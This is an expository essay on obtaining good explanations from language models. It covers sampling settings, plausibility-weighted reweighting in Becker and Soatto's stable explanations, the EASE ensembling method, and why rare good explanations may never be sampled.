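# Sampling high-quality explanations from language models

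## Explanations as random samples from a model

A large language model is a program that continues text. When asked for the reasons behind an answer to a question, it writes an explanation of why the answer holds. The term "explanation" (some researchers prefer "rationale") covers both a justification that follows an answer and the step-by-step reasoning that many models write before giving one. A model can write a vast number of explanations for the same answer, some good and many poor, and each request draws one more or less at random. Sampling high-quality explanations is the problem of obtaining the good ones.

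In *Cycles of Thought*, Becker and Soatto (2024) wanted to know how far to trust a model's answer, so they sampled several explanations for each question, scored how believable each one was, and gave the more believable ones more weight. They conceded that the model might have better explanations that their sample did not contain.

### One token at a time

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Given the question and the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software running the model picks the next token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. This repeats until the software picks an end-of-text marker or the text reaches a length limit. A model used this way is called the generator. Each pick changes the probabilities of all later tokens,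 so if one run picks "because" where another picks "although", the two may finish with quite different arguments.

Developers usually adjust the probabilities before the pick. Suppose that at some position only three tokens have any real chance, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 (invented for illustration). Temperature is a number t that sharpens or flattens this distribution. The model's raw output is a score u for each token, and the probability of token i becomes

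exp(uᵢ / t) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / t),

which amounts to raising each original probability to the power 1/t and rescaling so that they add up to 1. At t = 1 nothing changes. At t = 0.5 the three probabilities become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. As t approaches 0 the first token wins every time.

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced top-p sampling under the name nucleus sampling. The method ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and rescales those probabilities to sum to 1. With p = 0.9, the first two tokens in the example remain, at about 0.67 and 0.33, and the third can no longer occur. The paper proposed this cutoff because GPT-2 drifted into gibberish when it sampled from the full distribution. Tens of thousands of tokens were each very improbable, but together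 they created a sizeable chance of picking a bad one.

Low temperature makes unlikely tokens rarer but leaves them all possible (Zenn and Geiping, 2026, *When are likely answers right?*), whereas top-p removes some outright. A rare explanation that needs a removed token at even one position therefore has zero probability in that exact wording.

Users of the newest commercial models often cannot change the sampling settings. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, tells developers to remove temperature and top-p from any request that has reasoning turned on, and reasoning cannot be turned off in GPT-6 Astra. The guide also tells them to remove requests for token probabilities, so users cannot see those either. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), setting temperature or top-p on Claude Haiku 5.5 can return an error.

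The random pick is the main reason two runs on the same question differ, but runs can differ even without it. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so every run should be identical. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which the company asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman a thousand times at temperature 0 and got 80 distinct texts. All thousand agreed for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". The cause was rounding. The number of requests that a server handles together affects the order in which it adds numbers, which changes the results very slightly. When two tokens have nearly equal probabilities, that can change which one is picked. When the company replaced the relevant calculations with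 versions whose results don't depend on the number of requests, all thousand texts were identical.

### What the probability of an explanation measures

Since the generator picks tokens in sequence, the probability of a whole explanation e for a question q is a product:

P(e | q) = P(e₁ | q) × P(e₂ | q, e₁) × P(e₃ | q, e₁, e₂) × …

with one factor for every token. The product shrinks fast. An explanation of 200 tokens, each with a comfortable probability of 0.9, has a probability of about 7 in ten billion. No exact wording of any length is likely, and it makes more sense to speak of kinds of explanation, where a kind takes in all the wordings that make the same argument and its probability is the sum of theirs.

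Each factor in the product reflects how usual a token is at that point, given the text the model learned from and any later training, not whether the argument is good. Replacing a common word that had probability 0.5 with an exact but unusual synonym at 0.01 doesn't change the reasoning, but it makes the whole explanation about 50 times less probable. The ratio is approximate because the probabilities of later tokens also change.

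Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, documented this effect for short answers in GPT-2 and GPT-3. One question is what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the only sensible option listed is "Whirlpool bath". A model gives much more probability to "Bathtub", which is not listed, because people write it more often. Another is which nation in North America is the most populous. GPT-3 rates "USA" above "Canada", but it rates "Canada" higher when "USA" is replaced with "U.S. of A.", even though its knowledge of populations is the same. These results come from old models and cover only answers of a few words, but the product formula has not changed, and an explanation has many more places for an unusual phrase.

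Searching for the most probable text did not help with GPT-2. In the 2019 paper on top-p, using this method to continue a news story about unicorns produced the name of a Mexican university over and over. Each repetition of a phrase made another repetition more probable.

The most direct evidence about explanations themselves comes from Becker and Soatto. They gave GPT-3.5-Turbo questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, along with either a right or a wrong answer, and asked why that answer could be correct. They then computed each explanation's average log-probability per token. Explanations for right answers scored slightly higher on average, but the two distributions overlapped so heavily that the score was little use for telling them apart. The experiment classified each explanation only by whether its answer was right, so a bad argument for a right answer was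 grouped with good ones.

Newer evidence concerns only final answers. Zenn and Geiping compared the probability of whole responses with the correctness of their answers, on six benchmarks and with open models of up to about 8 billion parameters. Across different questions in the same benchmark, more probable responses were often more accurate. Among 32 responses to the same question, however, the correlation was negative as often as positive and averaged about zero, except on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, where it was positive on average. Choosing among explanations for one question is much more like comparing responses to the same question, where probability seems to be a poor guide outside mathematics.

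### Likely, plausible, correct, faithful

It is easy to run together four things that one might want from an explanation.

An explanation is likely if the generator gives it a high probability. An explanation that mentions the "United States" is more likely than the same explanation with "U.S. of A." instead, though both have the same content.

*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) calls an explanation plausible if it is coherent with human reasoning and understanding. In one of its examples, a model is asked whether "David Silva took a throw in" is a believable sentence about football. The model answers no, with the explanation that goalkeepers or defenders usually take throws and Silva is a midfielder. Someone who knows little about football might well accept this explanation. A plausibility score rates how convincing an explanation seems to a reader, usually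 between 0 and 1. The score may come from a person, another model, or the generator itself under a different prompt.

A correct explanation makes true claims, and its steps support the answer. For example, we can solve 2x + 5 = 15 by subtracting 5 from both sides to get 2x = 10, then halving both sides to get x = 5. An incorrect explanation can still lead to a correct answer. Becker and Soatto give the example of "the answer is always (a)", which explains nothing but leads to the right choice whenever that choice is (a).

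A faithful explanation reports what produced the model's answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that assesses patients for heart disease. The model gives different answers for two patients whose profiles differ only in age, so age must have made the difference, and a faithful explanation should mention it. An explanation can be correct without being faithful. If a model had memorised that x = 5 and then wrote out the algebra above, the algebra would be valid but would not be how the model got the answer.

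Here, a good explanation is one that is correct and accounts for what it is meant to explain, whether or not it is faithful. Plausibility matters because it is usually what we can measure. Correctness is easy to check in arithmetic but much harder to check in a legal argument or a diagnosis, so a method for these harder cases has to rely on some score of how sound the explanation looks.

### The problem

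Becker and Soatto addressed the gap between likely and good explanations by keeping every sampled explanation but weighting it in proportion to its plausibility score. This adjusts the distribution that the LLM supplies, they write, "but better explanations may still exist that are not sampled by the LLM". They suggest, but did not test, using the score to accept or reject explanations as the LLM generates them, which they expect would improve quality but add complexity. They describe how to sample high-quality explanations efficiently as an open question.

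This limitation matters because sampled explanations are used to decide how far to trust a model's answers. In Becker and Soatto's main experiments, five explanations per multiple-choice question, drawn at temperature 0.7, determined the confidence assigned to an answer. They judged the method by how well its confidence separated right final answers from wrong ones, not by the quality of the explanations. Still, they note that if the sampled explanations are poor, the reweighted distribution will be inaccurate too. For example, five weak explanations that all support the same wrong answer can make that answer seem reliable.

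Developers also use sampled text to train models. In reinforcement learning, they draw responses from a model, reward some of them, and adjust the model so that similar text becomes more probable. Thinking Machines describes one such run on mathematics problems, with responses of up to 4,096 tokens. This training can't directly reward a line of reasoning that never appears in the samples. Zenn and Geiping warn that a model trained on its own most probable outputs, without any outside check, may reinforce responses with increasingly wrong final answers if it is not accurate enough at the start.

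The third use is checking for mistakes. Doctors and lawyers who read a model's reasons before acting on its advice rely on those reasons to expose mistakes, as do companies that monitor their models by reading their reasoning. Mayne and colleagues found some support for this. Across 18 recent models, seeing a model's explanation helped other models predict its answers to similar cases, although 5–15% of the explanations were highly misleading. Agarwal and colleagues are more worried, and cite evidence that people over-rely on explanations even when they are incorrect. The person checking typically sees only one sampled explanation. If it is a weak explanation of a right answer, they may discard good advice, with no way of knowing that the same model could have produced a better explanation.

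A small example illustrates the difficulty, and the calculations in later sections use it. It has one question with four kinds of explanation, and all the numbers are invented.

| Kind | What the explanation does | Generator probability | Plausibility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Restates the answer in other words | 0.60 | 0.3 |
| B | Gives a relevant fact without connecting it to the answer | 0.30 | 0.6 |
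| C | Gives the main argument but skips a step | 0.0999 | 0.9 |
| D | Gives the whole argument | 0.0001 | 0.98 |

Kind D is the best of the four, and the scorer, meaning whatever supplies the plausibility scores, would give it 0.98. The scorer in this example ranks all four kinds correctly, which real scorers do not always do. The generator produces the better kinds less often. In ten thousand draws, one would expect about 6,000 explanations of kind A, 3,000 of kind B, 999 of kind C and one of kind D. Someone who draws five, as Becker and Soatto did, will mostly get A and B, with perhaps one C, and is very unlikely to get a D.

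## Reweighting sampled explanations by plausibility

Becker and Soatto call their method stable explanations. It takes a multiple-choice question and produces a confidence for each answer option. The idea comes from how people judge answers: we feel sure of an answer when we can think of a likely explanation for it and no reasonable explanation for the others. Ideally, one would go through every explanation e that the model could write for a question q, work out how strongly each one supports an answer a, and average the results:

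P(a | q) = Σₑ P(a | q, e) × P(e | q).

The sum has infinitely many terms, so the method replaces it with a small sample, weighted by plausibility.

### The algorithm

The procedure uses one model under three different prompts.

1. Sample N explanations. The first prompt contains the question and asks for detailed reasoning followed by an answer letter. The software throws the letter away and keeps the reasoning. Doing this N times gives the explanations e₁ to e_N.
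2. Score each explanation. The second prompt presents the question as a premise and the explanation as a hypothesis, and asks whether the hypothesis is correct, true or false. The probability that the model gives to "true" is the entailment probability, sₙ, which serves as the plausibility score.
3. Turn the scores into weights that add up to 1: wₙ = sₙ / (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N).
4. Find out which answer each explanation supports. The third prompt contains the question and presents the explanation as an argument, then breaks off after the words "The correct answer is". The software records the probability of every possible letter, P(a | q, eₙ), and not just one chosen letter.
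5. Average these answer distributions, using the weights: the confidence in a is w₁P(a | q, e₁) + … + w_N P(a | q, e_N).

In practice, the "entailment" score is a general rating of whether the explanation is correct, given the question. The name is used loosely. In logic, a premise entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is. Most good explanations would fail this test, since an exam question about a patient does not entail the medical facts needed to answer it.

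In the example with kinds A to D, suppose that five draws produce three explanations of kind A, one B and one C. The scores are 0.3 for each A, 0.6 for the B and 0.9 for the C. Dividing each score by their total, 2.4, gives weights of 0.125 for each A, 0.25 for the B and 0.375 for the C. Suppose also that the right option has a probability of 0.5 after an A, 0.7 after a B and 0.9 after a C (these numbers are invented too). The confidence in the right option is then 0.62 with a plain average and 0.70 with the weighted average.

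Because the weights add up to 1, only the ratios between the scores matter. If all five explanations scored 0.05, each would have a weight of 0.2, the same as if all five had scored 0.95. The weights therefore don't show whether the whole sample is poor. If there is only one explanation, its weight is always 1, whatever its score.

### What the weights aim for

A weighted sample imitates some distribution, and it helps to know which. Let f(e) be anything we might want to average over explanations, such as the probability of a given option after explanation e. The method computes

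(s₁f(e₁) + … + s_N f(e_N)) / (s₁ + … + s_N).

Divide the top and the bottom by N. As N grows, the top approaches Σₑ P(e | q) s(e) f(e), because each explanation turns up in proportion to its generator probability. The bottom approaches Σₑ P(e | q) s(e). Their ratio is the average of f under a distribution π with

π(e) ∝ P(e | q) × s(e),

where ∝ means "proportional to". In other words, the method aims at the generator's probability times the score. Statisticians call this technique self-normalised importance sampling. Its general rule is that draws from a distribution P can stand in for draws from a target π, provided that each draw has a weight proportional to π/P. To make the score alone the target, each explanation would need the weight s(e) / P(e | q).

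Becker and Soatto's formula for the reweighted distribution divides an explanation's score by the sum of the scores. The generator's probability does not appear in the formula, but it still affects the result through sampling. Kind A makes up about 60% of the draws, so the final average contains many A terms. If a developer removed near-duplicates before computing the weights, much of this effect would disappear and the method would approximate a different distribution.

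For the four kinds of explanation, the two targets look like this:

| Kind | Generator probability | Share when the target is probability × score | Share when the target is score alone | Weight per draw for score alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 2 |
| C | 0.0999 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 9 |
| D | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.35 | 9,800 |

Reweighting works as hoped among the common kinds. A's share falls from 0.60 to 0.40, C's doubles, and the average score of an explanation rises from 0.45 to 0.54. But D, the best kind, only goes from one in ten thousand to about two in ten thousand. Reweighting multiplies a kind's share by its score divided by the original average score. Since scores stop at 1, no share can grow by more than a factor of 1/0.45, or about 2.2.

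The score-alone target would be close to useless with five draws, although it looks much better in theory because it makes D the most common kind. Only about one sample of five in two thousand would contain a D. D would get nearly all the weight in that sample and none in the others. Real text adds another problem, because the probability in the formula belongs to an exact wording. Dividing by it would reward long and odd wordings, which are the least probable. And with no limit on length, infinitely many texts have a decent score, so "in proportion to score alone" does not define a distribution.

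Becker and Soatto seem to have wanted the product of the generator's probability and the entailment probability. They describe the method in Bayesian terms, with the entailment probability as the likelihood. In an appendix they compare it to Solomonoff induction, an idealised way of making predictions that averages over all computer programs that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. In their version, explanations replace programs, and the generator's probability replaces the preference for short programs. This is sensible if improbable text is usually bad text. But a sound explanation that the generator seldom writes also gets a low prior, which the entailment score can offset only slightly.

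Reweighting cannot give probability to an explanation that had none. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for training. It approximates a small step of reinforcement learning as multiplying the probability of every line of reasoning by a positive factor, larger for higher rewards, and then rescaling. A line of reasoning has a non-zero probability after such a step if and only if it had one before. Guo and colleagues present this as an idealised account of a single step, not of a whole training run. The same argument holds for reweighting by score, except that a score of exactly 0 can remove an explanation. A finite sample restricts reweighting further, because every explanation outside the five draws has a weight of zero, however probable it was.

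Unequal weights also make a sample less informative than its size suggests. The usual measure is the effective sample size,

(s₁ + … + s_N)² / (s₁² + … + s_N²),

which equals N when all the scores are the same and approaches 1 when one score dwarfs the rest. For the scores 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 it is 2.4² / 1.44 = 4.0, so the five weighted explanations are worth about four equally weighted ones. That is a small loss. Under the score-alone weights, the same five draws would be worth 1.8, and with a D in place of the C they would be worth barely more than 1.

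A high effective sample size does not show that the explanations are good, because it depends only on how evenly the weights are spread over the explanations in the sample. For example, five draws of kind A, each with a score of 0.3, have an effective sample size of 5.0.

### The experiments of 2024

Becker and Soatto tested the method on five sets of multiple-choice questions: CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge), TruthfulQA, MedQA (medical exams), and the professional law and conceptual physics parts of MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions. They used long-outdated versions of GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, with up to 250 questions per set for GPT-3.5-turbo and, to save money, 100 for GPT-4-turbo. Every method that needed several samples or guesses used five. All the results concern confidence in final answers.

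They used three measures.

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen question the model answered correctly has higher confidence than a randomly chosen one it got wrong, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, rewards confidence scores that help a user decide which answers to keep. It is roughly the average of the model's accuracy on its most confident 10% of answers, its most confident 20%, and so on up to the full set. This paper plots accuracy, so higher is better; some researchers plot errors instead, which makes lower better. Uninformative confidence gives an AURC equal to the model's overall accuracy, so a more accurate model tends to have a higher AURC under any method.

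Calibration error compares stated confidence with actual accuracy. The software sorts answers into ten groups by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps. Lower is better. This measure can diverge from the other two. For example, a model that is right 85% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.85 has a calibration error of zero but an AUROC of 0.5, because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

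The table shows averages over the five question sets. "Voting" means sampling five step-by-step responses and using the share that agree on an answer as the confidence in that answer. Becker and Soatto ran their method with two prompts for writing explanations, a simple default and one with instructions to think step by step.

| Method | GPT-3.5 AUROC | GPT-3.5 AURC | GPT-3.5 calibration error | GPT-4 AUROC | GPT-4 AURC | GPT-4 calibration error |
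|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.610 | 0.656 | 0.266 | 0.671 | 0.876 | 0.144 |
| Five guesses with stated probabilities | 0.619 | 0.669 | 0.162 | 0.731 | 0.886 | 0.139 |
| Probability of the answer letter | 0.742 | 0.755 | 0.304 | 0.797 | 0.908 | 0.144 |
| Voting | 0.789 | 0.761 | 0.150 | 0.801 | 0.908 | 0.137 |
| Stable explanations, default | 0.800 | 0.784 | 0.189 | 0.859 | 0.934 | 0.139 |
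| Stable explanations, step by step | 0.802 | 0.782 | 0.176 | 0.852 | 0.928 | 0.138 |

With GPT-4-turbo, AUROC rose from 0.801 for the best baseline to 0.859, but with GPT-3.5-turbo it rose by only about 0.01. Calibration did not improve for either model, and for GPT-3.5-turbo it was worse than with voting. Becker and Soatto play down the calibration results, arguing that the measure assumes test questions resemble those used for calibration and that its value depends on how one forms the groups.

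They also report that AUROC and AURC improved on every question set with GPT-4-turbo. For AUROC, this is true only if one takes the better of the two prompts for each question set. The default prompt scored below voting on MedQA (0.818 against 0.830) and physics (0.870 against 0.877), and the step-by-step prompt scored well below it on law (0.713 against 0.768). These comparisons depend on few errors. GPT-4-turbo answered 92% of the physics questions correctly, so its AUROC there depends on where about eight wrong answers fell in the ranking.

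Becker and Soatto suspected that the method helps most with long, complex questions, since GPT-3.5-turbo gained most on TruthfulQA and law and lost a little on the short questions of CommonsenseQA and physics. The GPT-4-turbo results do not fit this pattern well. GPT-4-turbo's largest gain in AUROC was on CommonsenseQA, which has the shortest questions, and it gained only 0.014 on law, which has the longest.

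Choosing the option with the highest confidence also gave more correct answers than asking the model once. GPT-3.5-turbo went from 57% to 72% on physics and from 46% to 56% on law, while GPT-4-turbo gained zero to six percentage points. Becker and Soatto acknowledge that many methods that sample and combine several responses improve accuracy, so we can learn little about the weights from these gains.

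### What the weights contributed

Unlike voting, stable explanations weights each explanation by its score and averages full answer distributions instead of counting single letters. Becker and Soatto tested these two differences separately on GPT-3.5-turbo in an ablation, which removes one component at a time. The ablation is the paper's most relevant evidence on reweighting, and it is much weaker than the headline results.

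One condition kept the answer distributions but gave every explanation the same weight. Averaged over the five question sets, its AUROC was 0.805, above every baseline. Adding the entailment weights raised AUROC to 0.811 and AURC from 0.774 to 0.790, but calibration error got slightly worse, from 0.169 to 0.180, and accuracy fell from 68.4% to 67.0%. Most of the gains in AUROC and AURC came from MedQA and law. On CommonsenseQA and TruthfulQA, the weights lowered AUROC slightly.

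Even the 0.006 gain in AUROC is doubtful, because the law row of the ablation table seems to come from a different version of the method. That row gives the full method an AUROC of 0.792 and an AURC of 0.670. In the main results, the step-by-step prompt has those figures on law, while the default prompt has 0.736 and 0.642. The other four rows match the default prompt. With the default prompt's law figures, the full method's average AUROC drops to 0.800, slightly below the 0.805 for uniform weights, and the AURC gain shrinks to 0.010. We can't tell which prompt produced the uniform-weight figures for law, so the right comparison remains unclear. The reported accuracy on MedQA also differs, at 63.3% in the ablation and 68% in an appendix.

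The second condition kept the entailment weights but applied them to votes. Becker and Soatto did not compare this with ordinary voting, but their tables report results for both. Average AUROC was 0.767 with weighted votes and 0.789 with unweighted votes, and the weighted version was worse on four of the five sets. The two rows may come from separate samples, so a small difference would not be meaningful. Still, these results provide no evidence that entailment weights help on their own.

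I think most of the gain for GPT-3.5-turbo came from the answer distributions, and the weights added little or nothing. Nobody has published the same breakdown for GPT-4-turbo, where the method had its largest advantage. A stronger model may well be a better scorer, but the paper doesn't test that.

Becker and Soatto also tested GPT-3.5-turbo with one, three and five explanations. Calibration error fell gradually on every question set as the number increased. The other two measures soon levelled off on CommonsenseQA but were still improving at five explanations on MedQA and law, so a larger sample might have helped there. Part of the improvement must come from averaging more explanations, since the weights have no effect when there is only one.

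Changing the order of explanation and answer gave a clearer result. In the default prompt, the explanation comes first. When Becker and Soatto asked GPT-3.5-turbo for the answer first, all three measures got worse on all five question sets. Average AUROC fell from 0.800 to 0.766, and calibration error rose from 0.189 to 0.249. They conclude that explanations written before the answer are of higher quality. That is plausible, but they inferred it from the confidence results and did not examine the explanations. Alternatively, an explanation written afterwards may support whichever answer the model has already given. Given that explanation, the model would then mostly choose the same answer again, right or wrong, so the explanation would add little information about whether the answer is correct.

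### Explanation-aware ensembling

*Explanation-aware Soft Ensemble Empowers Large Language Model In-context Learning* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly the same formula, but to get more correct answers rather than better confidence estimates. Its method, EASE, multiplies each explanation's score by the distribution over answers given that explanation, adds up the results, and picks the answer with the highest total.

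EASE differs mainly in its scorer. It shows the model examples of helpful and unhelpful explanations, then asks whether a new explanation can help it answer the question. The helpful examples are human-written explanations for a small set of solved questions. For the unhelpful ones, EASE has the model explain the same questions and keeps the explanations that lead to wrong answers. This needs no extra human labelling, but it teaches the scorer that an explanation is bad if it led to a wrong answer, which is only roughly true.

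Yu and colleagues sampled nine explanations per question and tested two sizes of Google's PaLM 2 model on seven sets of questions about commonsense, science and whether one sentence follows from another. These are the average accuracies of the final answers:

| Method | PaLM 2-S | PaLM 2-L |
|---|---|---|
| Voting | 69.2% | 82.2% |
| Weighted votes | 70.7% | 83.2% |
| Answer distributions, equal weights | 71.4% | 83.8% |
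| Answer distributions, weighted (EASE) | 71.9% | 84.4% |

As in Becker and Soatto's ablation, most of the gain comes from the answer distributions. Weighting by score adds about 0.6 points. According to Yu and colleagues, one reason the distributions matter so much is that in 10–15% of cases, the answer sampled after an explanation was not the model's most probable answer given that explanation. Averaging probabilities largely removes this sampling noise, which remains when votes are counted.

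Reweighting with a weak scorer can give worse results than leaving the sample alone, and the scorer's accuracy depends partly on the examples in its prompt. On the science questions of OpenbookQA, unweighted voting with PaLM 2-L was right 92.9% of the time. Weighting the votes by EASE's scores raised this to 93.5%, but weighting them by scores from a prompt without examples lowered it to 88.5%. The three methods ranked in the same order with the smaller model. These results are consistent with the poor performance of Becker and Soatto's weighted votes, since their entailment prompt also has no examples, but they don't carry over directly because that prompt uses a different question and a different model.

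Yu and colleagues also evaluated explanations directly, in one of the few tests here to do so. For 80 questions from each of two sets, they showed human raters one explanation that led to the correct answer and one that led to a wrong answer, and asked which explanation was better. EASE's scores matched the raters' choices more often than two older scoring methods, one based on word overlap and the other on a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The raters may have preferred an explanation partly because they could see that its answer was right, so this result doesn't show that EASE can pick the better of two explanations for the same answer.

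Both methods need token probabilities for the scores and the answer distributions, which users of GPT-6 Astra can't get. Yu and colleagues suggest instead asking the scoring question several times at a non-zero temperature and using the share of positive replies as the score. This multiplies the number of calls, and with few repetitions the scores would be coarse.

### Newer models and other uses of explanations

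Asking a model to state its confidence was the weakest method in Becker and Soatto's 2024 comparison. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) reports that models trained to reason at length before answering are consistently better calibrated than similar models without that training, apparently because they adjust their confidence as they reason. The advantage of stable explanations over stated confidence may therefore be smaller now.

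The broadest recent comparison is *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026). It covers 24 black-box methods, which use only the text a model produces. Wang and Zhang tested them on two Qwen3 models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini, with 500 questions from each of four question sets. Stable explanations is not among them and, as written, would not qualify because it needs token probabilities. The results therefore bear on the general idea of judging an answer by its explanations, not on Becker and Soatto's algorithm.

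Three of the 24 methods work with explanations. One, COTA, samples several lines of reasoning and measures how many of their steps agree with those in the original. Another, PathWeight, merges the sampled reasoning into a network and favours answers that many shared steps lead to. Neither rates how plausible an explanation is. On questions with free-form answers, COTA had an average AUROC of 0.698 and PathWeight 0.760. The best method, SteerConf, had 0.826. It measures the model's stated confidence under prompts that encourage more or less caution. On multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, COTA had 0.502 and PathWeight 0.629. Wang and Zhang suggest that COTA is too strict, since two sound explanations of the same answer can use different steps.

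The third method, T3, had the highest AUROC on the multiple-choice questions, 0.858. It asks the model to write an explanation for each option as though that option were true, puts all the explanations into one prompt, and asks for the most likely answers with their probabilities. T3 appears to be the published form of a method that Becker and Soatto had re-implemented for GPT-3.5-turbo. Their version had an AUROC of 0.706 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.853 for stable explanations. The models and implementations differ, so these results don't settle which method is better now. T3 also lowered DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy to 66%, from 78% when the model answered normally.

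T3 asks the model to argue for every option, including options it would rarely argue for unprompted. The other methods here (stable explanations, EASE, COTA and PathWeight) use the explanations the model writes when it answers the question.

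## Why the best explanation may never be sampled

Reweighting can only use the explanations in the sample. In the example with kinds A to D, the generator produces the complete argument (kind D) with a probability of only 0.0001.

A good explanation may be missing from a set of samples for three reasons. The sampling settings may rule it out, it may be too improbable to appear in the number of samples drawn, or the samples may express one idea in different words. Drawing more samples helps if the explanation is merely improbable, but not if the settings rule it out, and it helps little if nearly every sample repeats the same idea.

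### Explanations that the settings rule out

Whether top-p sampling removes a token depends on how the model distributes probability among the alternatives. Suppose the complete argument needs the word "unless" where the model gives it a probability of 0.01. If the model gives "because" a probability of 0.97, a cutoff of 0.95 keeps only "because", and "unless" can't occur. If the model spreads its probability evenly over a hundred words, "unless" still has a probability of 0.01, but the same cutoff removes only five of the hundred. Top-p therefore removes the most alternatives where the model concentrates probability on a few words, even when those words are wrong.

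Removing tokens rules out some wordings, but it rules out a whole kind of explanation only if every way of writing it needs a removed token. That could happen when an argument depends on an unusual first step, such as an algebraic substitution that the model hardly ever tries, because any rewording still has to include that step. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens with real explanations.

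Low temperature doesn't remove any words, but it can make unlikely ones so rare that the effect is nearly the same. A word with probability 0.01 is 50 times less likely than one with probability 0.5. At temperature 0.6, it becomes about 680 times less likely, and if an argument needs several such words, these reductions multiply.

A limit on output length also rules out longer explanations. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, gave two small Qwen3.5 models 64 attempts at each of 30 problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, 84–90% of attempts reached the limit before finishing, and the models found the right final answer to 40.0% of the problems at least once. Raising the limit to 65,536 tokens increased this to 96.7%, so more than half of the problems had looked too hard for these models only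 because the limit was too low.

### Explanations that are merely improbable

Let p be the probability that a single draw is good. The draw misses with probability 1 − p, and N independent draws all miss with probability (1 − p)^N. The probability that at least one of them is good is therefore

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

For the two best kinds in the example, this gives:

| Number of draws | Chance of at least one C | Chance of at least one D |
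|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 0.05% |
| 30 | 96% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 10% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 63% |
| 30,000 | nearly 100% | 95% |

If a single draw has a small probability p of producing the best explanation, it takes about 3/p draws to have a 95% chance of sampling it at least once. When p is 1 in 10,000, that is 30,000 draws. At 200 tokens per explanation, the model would generate six million tokens for one question, and the scorer would have to process them all.

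How much missing D matters depends on how good the next-best explanation is. A common method, best-of-N, draws N explanations and keeps the one with the highest score. In the example, the expected score of the explanation it keeps is 0.70 with five draws and 0.89 with thirty, compared with 0.98 for D. Thirty draws are enough for most purposes if C deserves its score of 0.9, but C is no substitute for D if the argument fails at the step C skips.

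The definition of "good" can therefore change p enormously. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a collection of mathematical proofs written by language models, lets graders pass a proof that skips a step if the step follows without much reasoning, but requires them to fail one that calls a step trivial when it is not immediately obvious. If C's missing step follows without much reasoning, C counts as good, p is 0.1, and 29 draws give a 95% chance of a good explanation. Otherwise, only D counts, and the same chance takes 30,000 draws.

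Voting does not help find a rare explanation because it picks the most common one. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares voting with best-of-N for final answers. The results depend on Δ, the probability of the correct answer minus that of the most likely wrong one. The number of draws needed is proportional to 1/Δ for best-of-N and 1/Δ² for voting. With Δ = 0.1, the paper's bounds guarantee 95% reliability with about 60 draws for best-of-N and 600 for voting. If a wrong answer is the most likely one, Δ is negative and voting usually fails. The best-of-N result assumes a scorer that always ranks the correct answer first.

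### Draws that repeat one idea

N draws rarely contain N different explanations. In the example, five draws contain 2.2 kinds on average, and sixteen contain 2.8.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured this repetition in 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They drew 16 responses to each prompt and estimated how many different meanings the responses contained, from 1 (all the same) to 16 (all unrelated). The fully trained models scored about 1.3 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, and 1.4 on algebra problems. Across the study's tasks, wording was at least as varied as in the untrained model, which makes near-duplicates easy to overlook.

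The researchers removed the models' preliminary reasoning before measuring, so these results concern the solutions a user would see. The estimate may understate the variety because it compares numerical summaries of each text's meaning, and two different arguments about the same problem can have very similar summaries.

### What training does to variety

A base model is trained only to continue text. Developers usually fine-tune it on examples of good responses and apply preference training, which raises the probability of responses that people or other models prefer. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) cites earlier studies in which two common forms of preference training, RLHF and DPO, made a model's output less diverse than the base model's.

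In Olmo 3, fine-tuning reduced diversity more than preference training did. Karouzos and colleagues compared two versions that went through the same types of training with different data. The version that reasons before answering lost 62% of the base model's diversity in fine-tuning and only 4% in preference training. Its fine-tuning data came from just two other models, which probably explains the large initial loss. The version that answers directly lost 38% in fine-tuning and 23% in preference training. Each ended up with a little over a third of the original diversity.

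This loss doesn't necessarily make explanations worse. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that the apparent drop is largely quality control. In their analysis, training suppressed irrelevant and unhelpful content and produced longer responses that combined information from several base-model responses. They found little evidence that it suppressed useful information. In the example, training that cut kind A from 0.60 to 0.05 and raised C to 0.65 would make the explanations less varied but better. Combining several partial explanations might also make a complete argument like D more likely.

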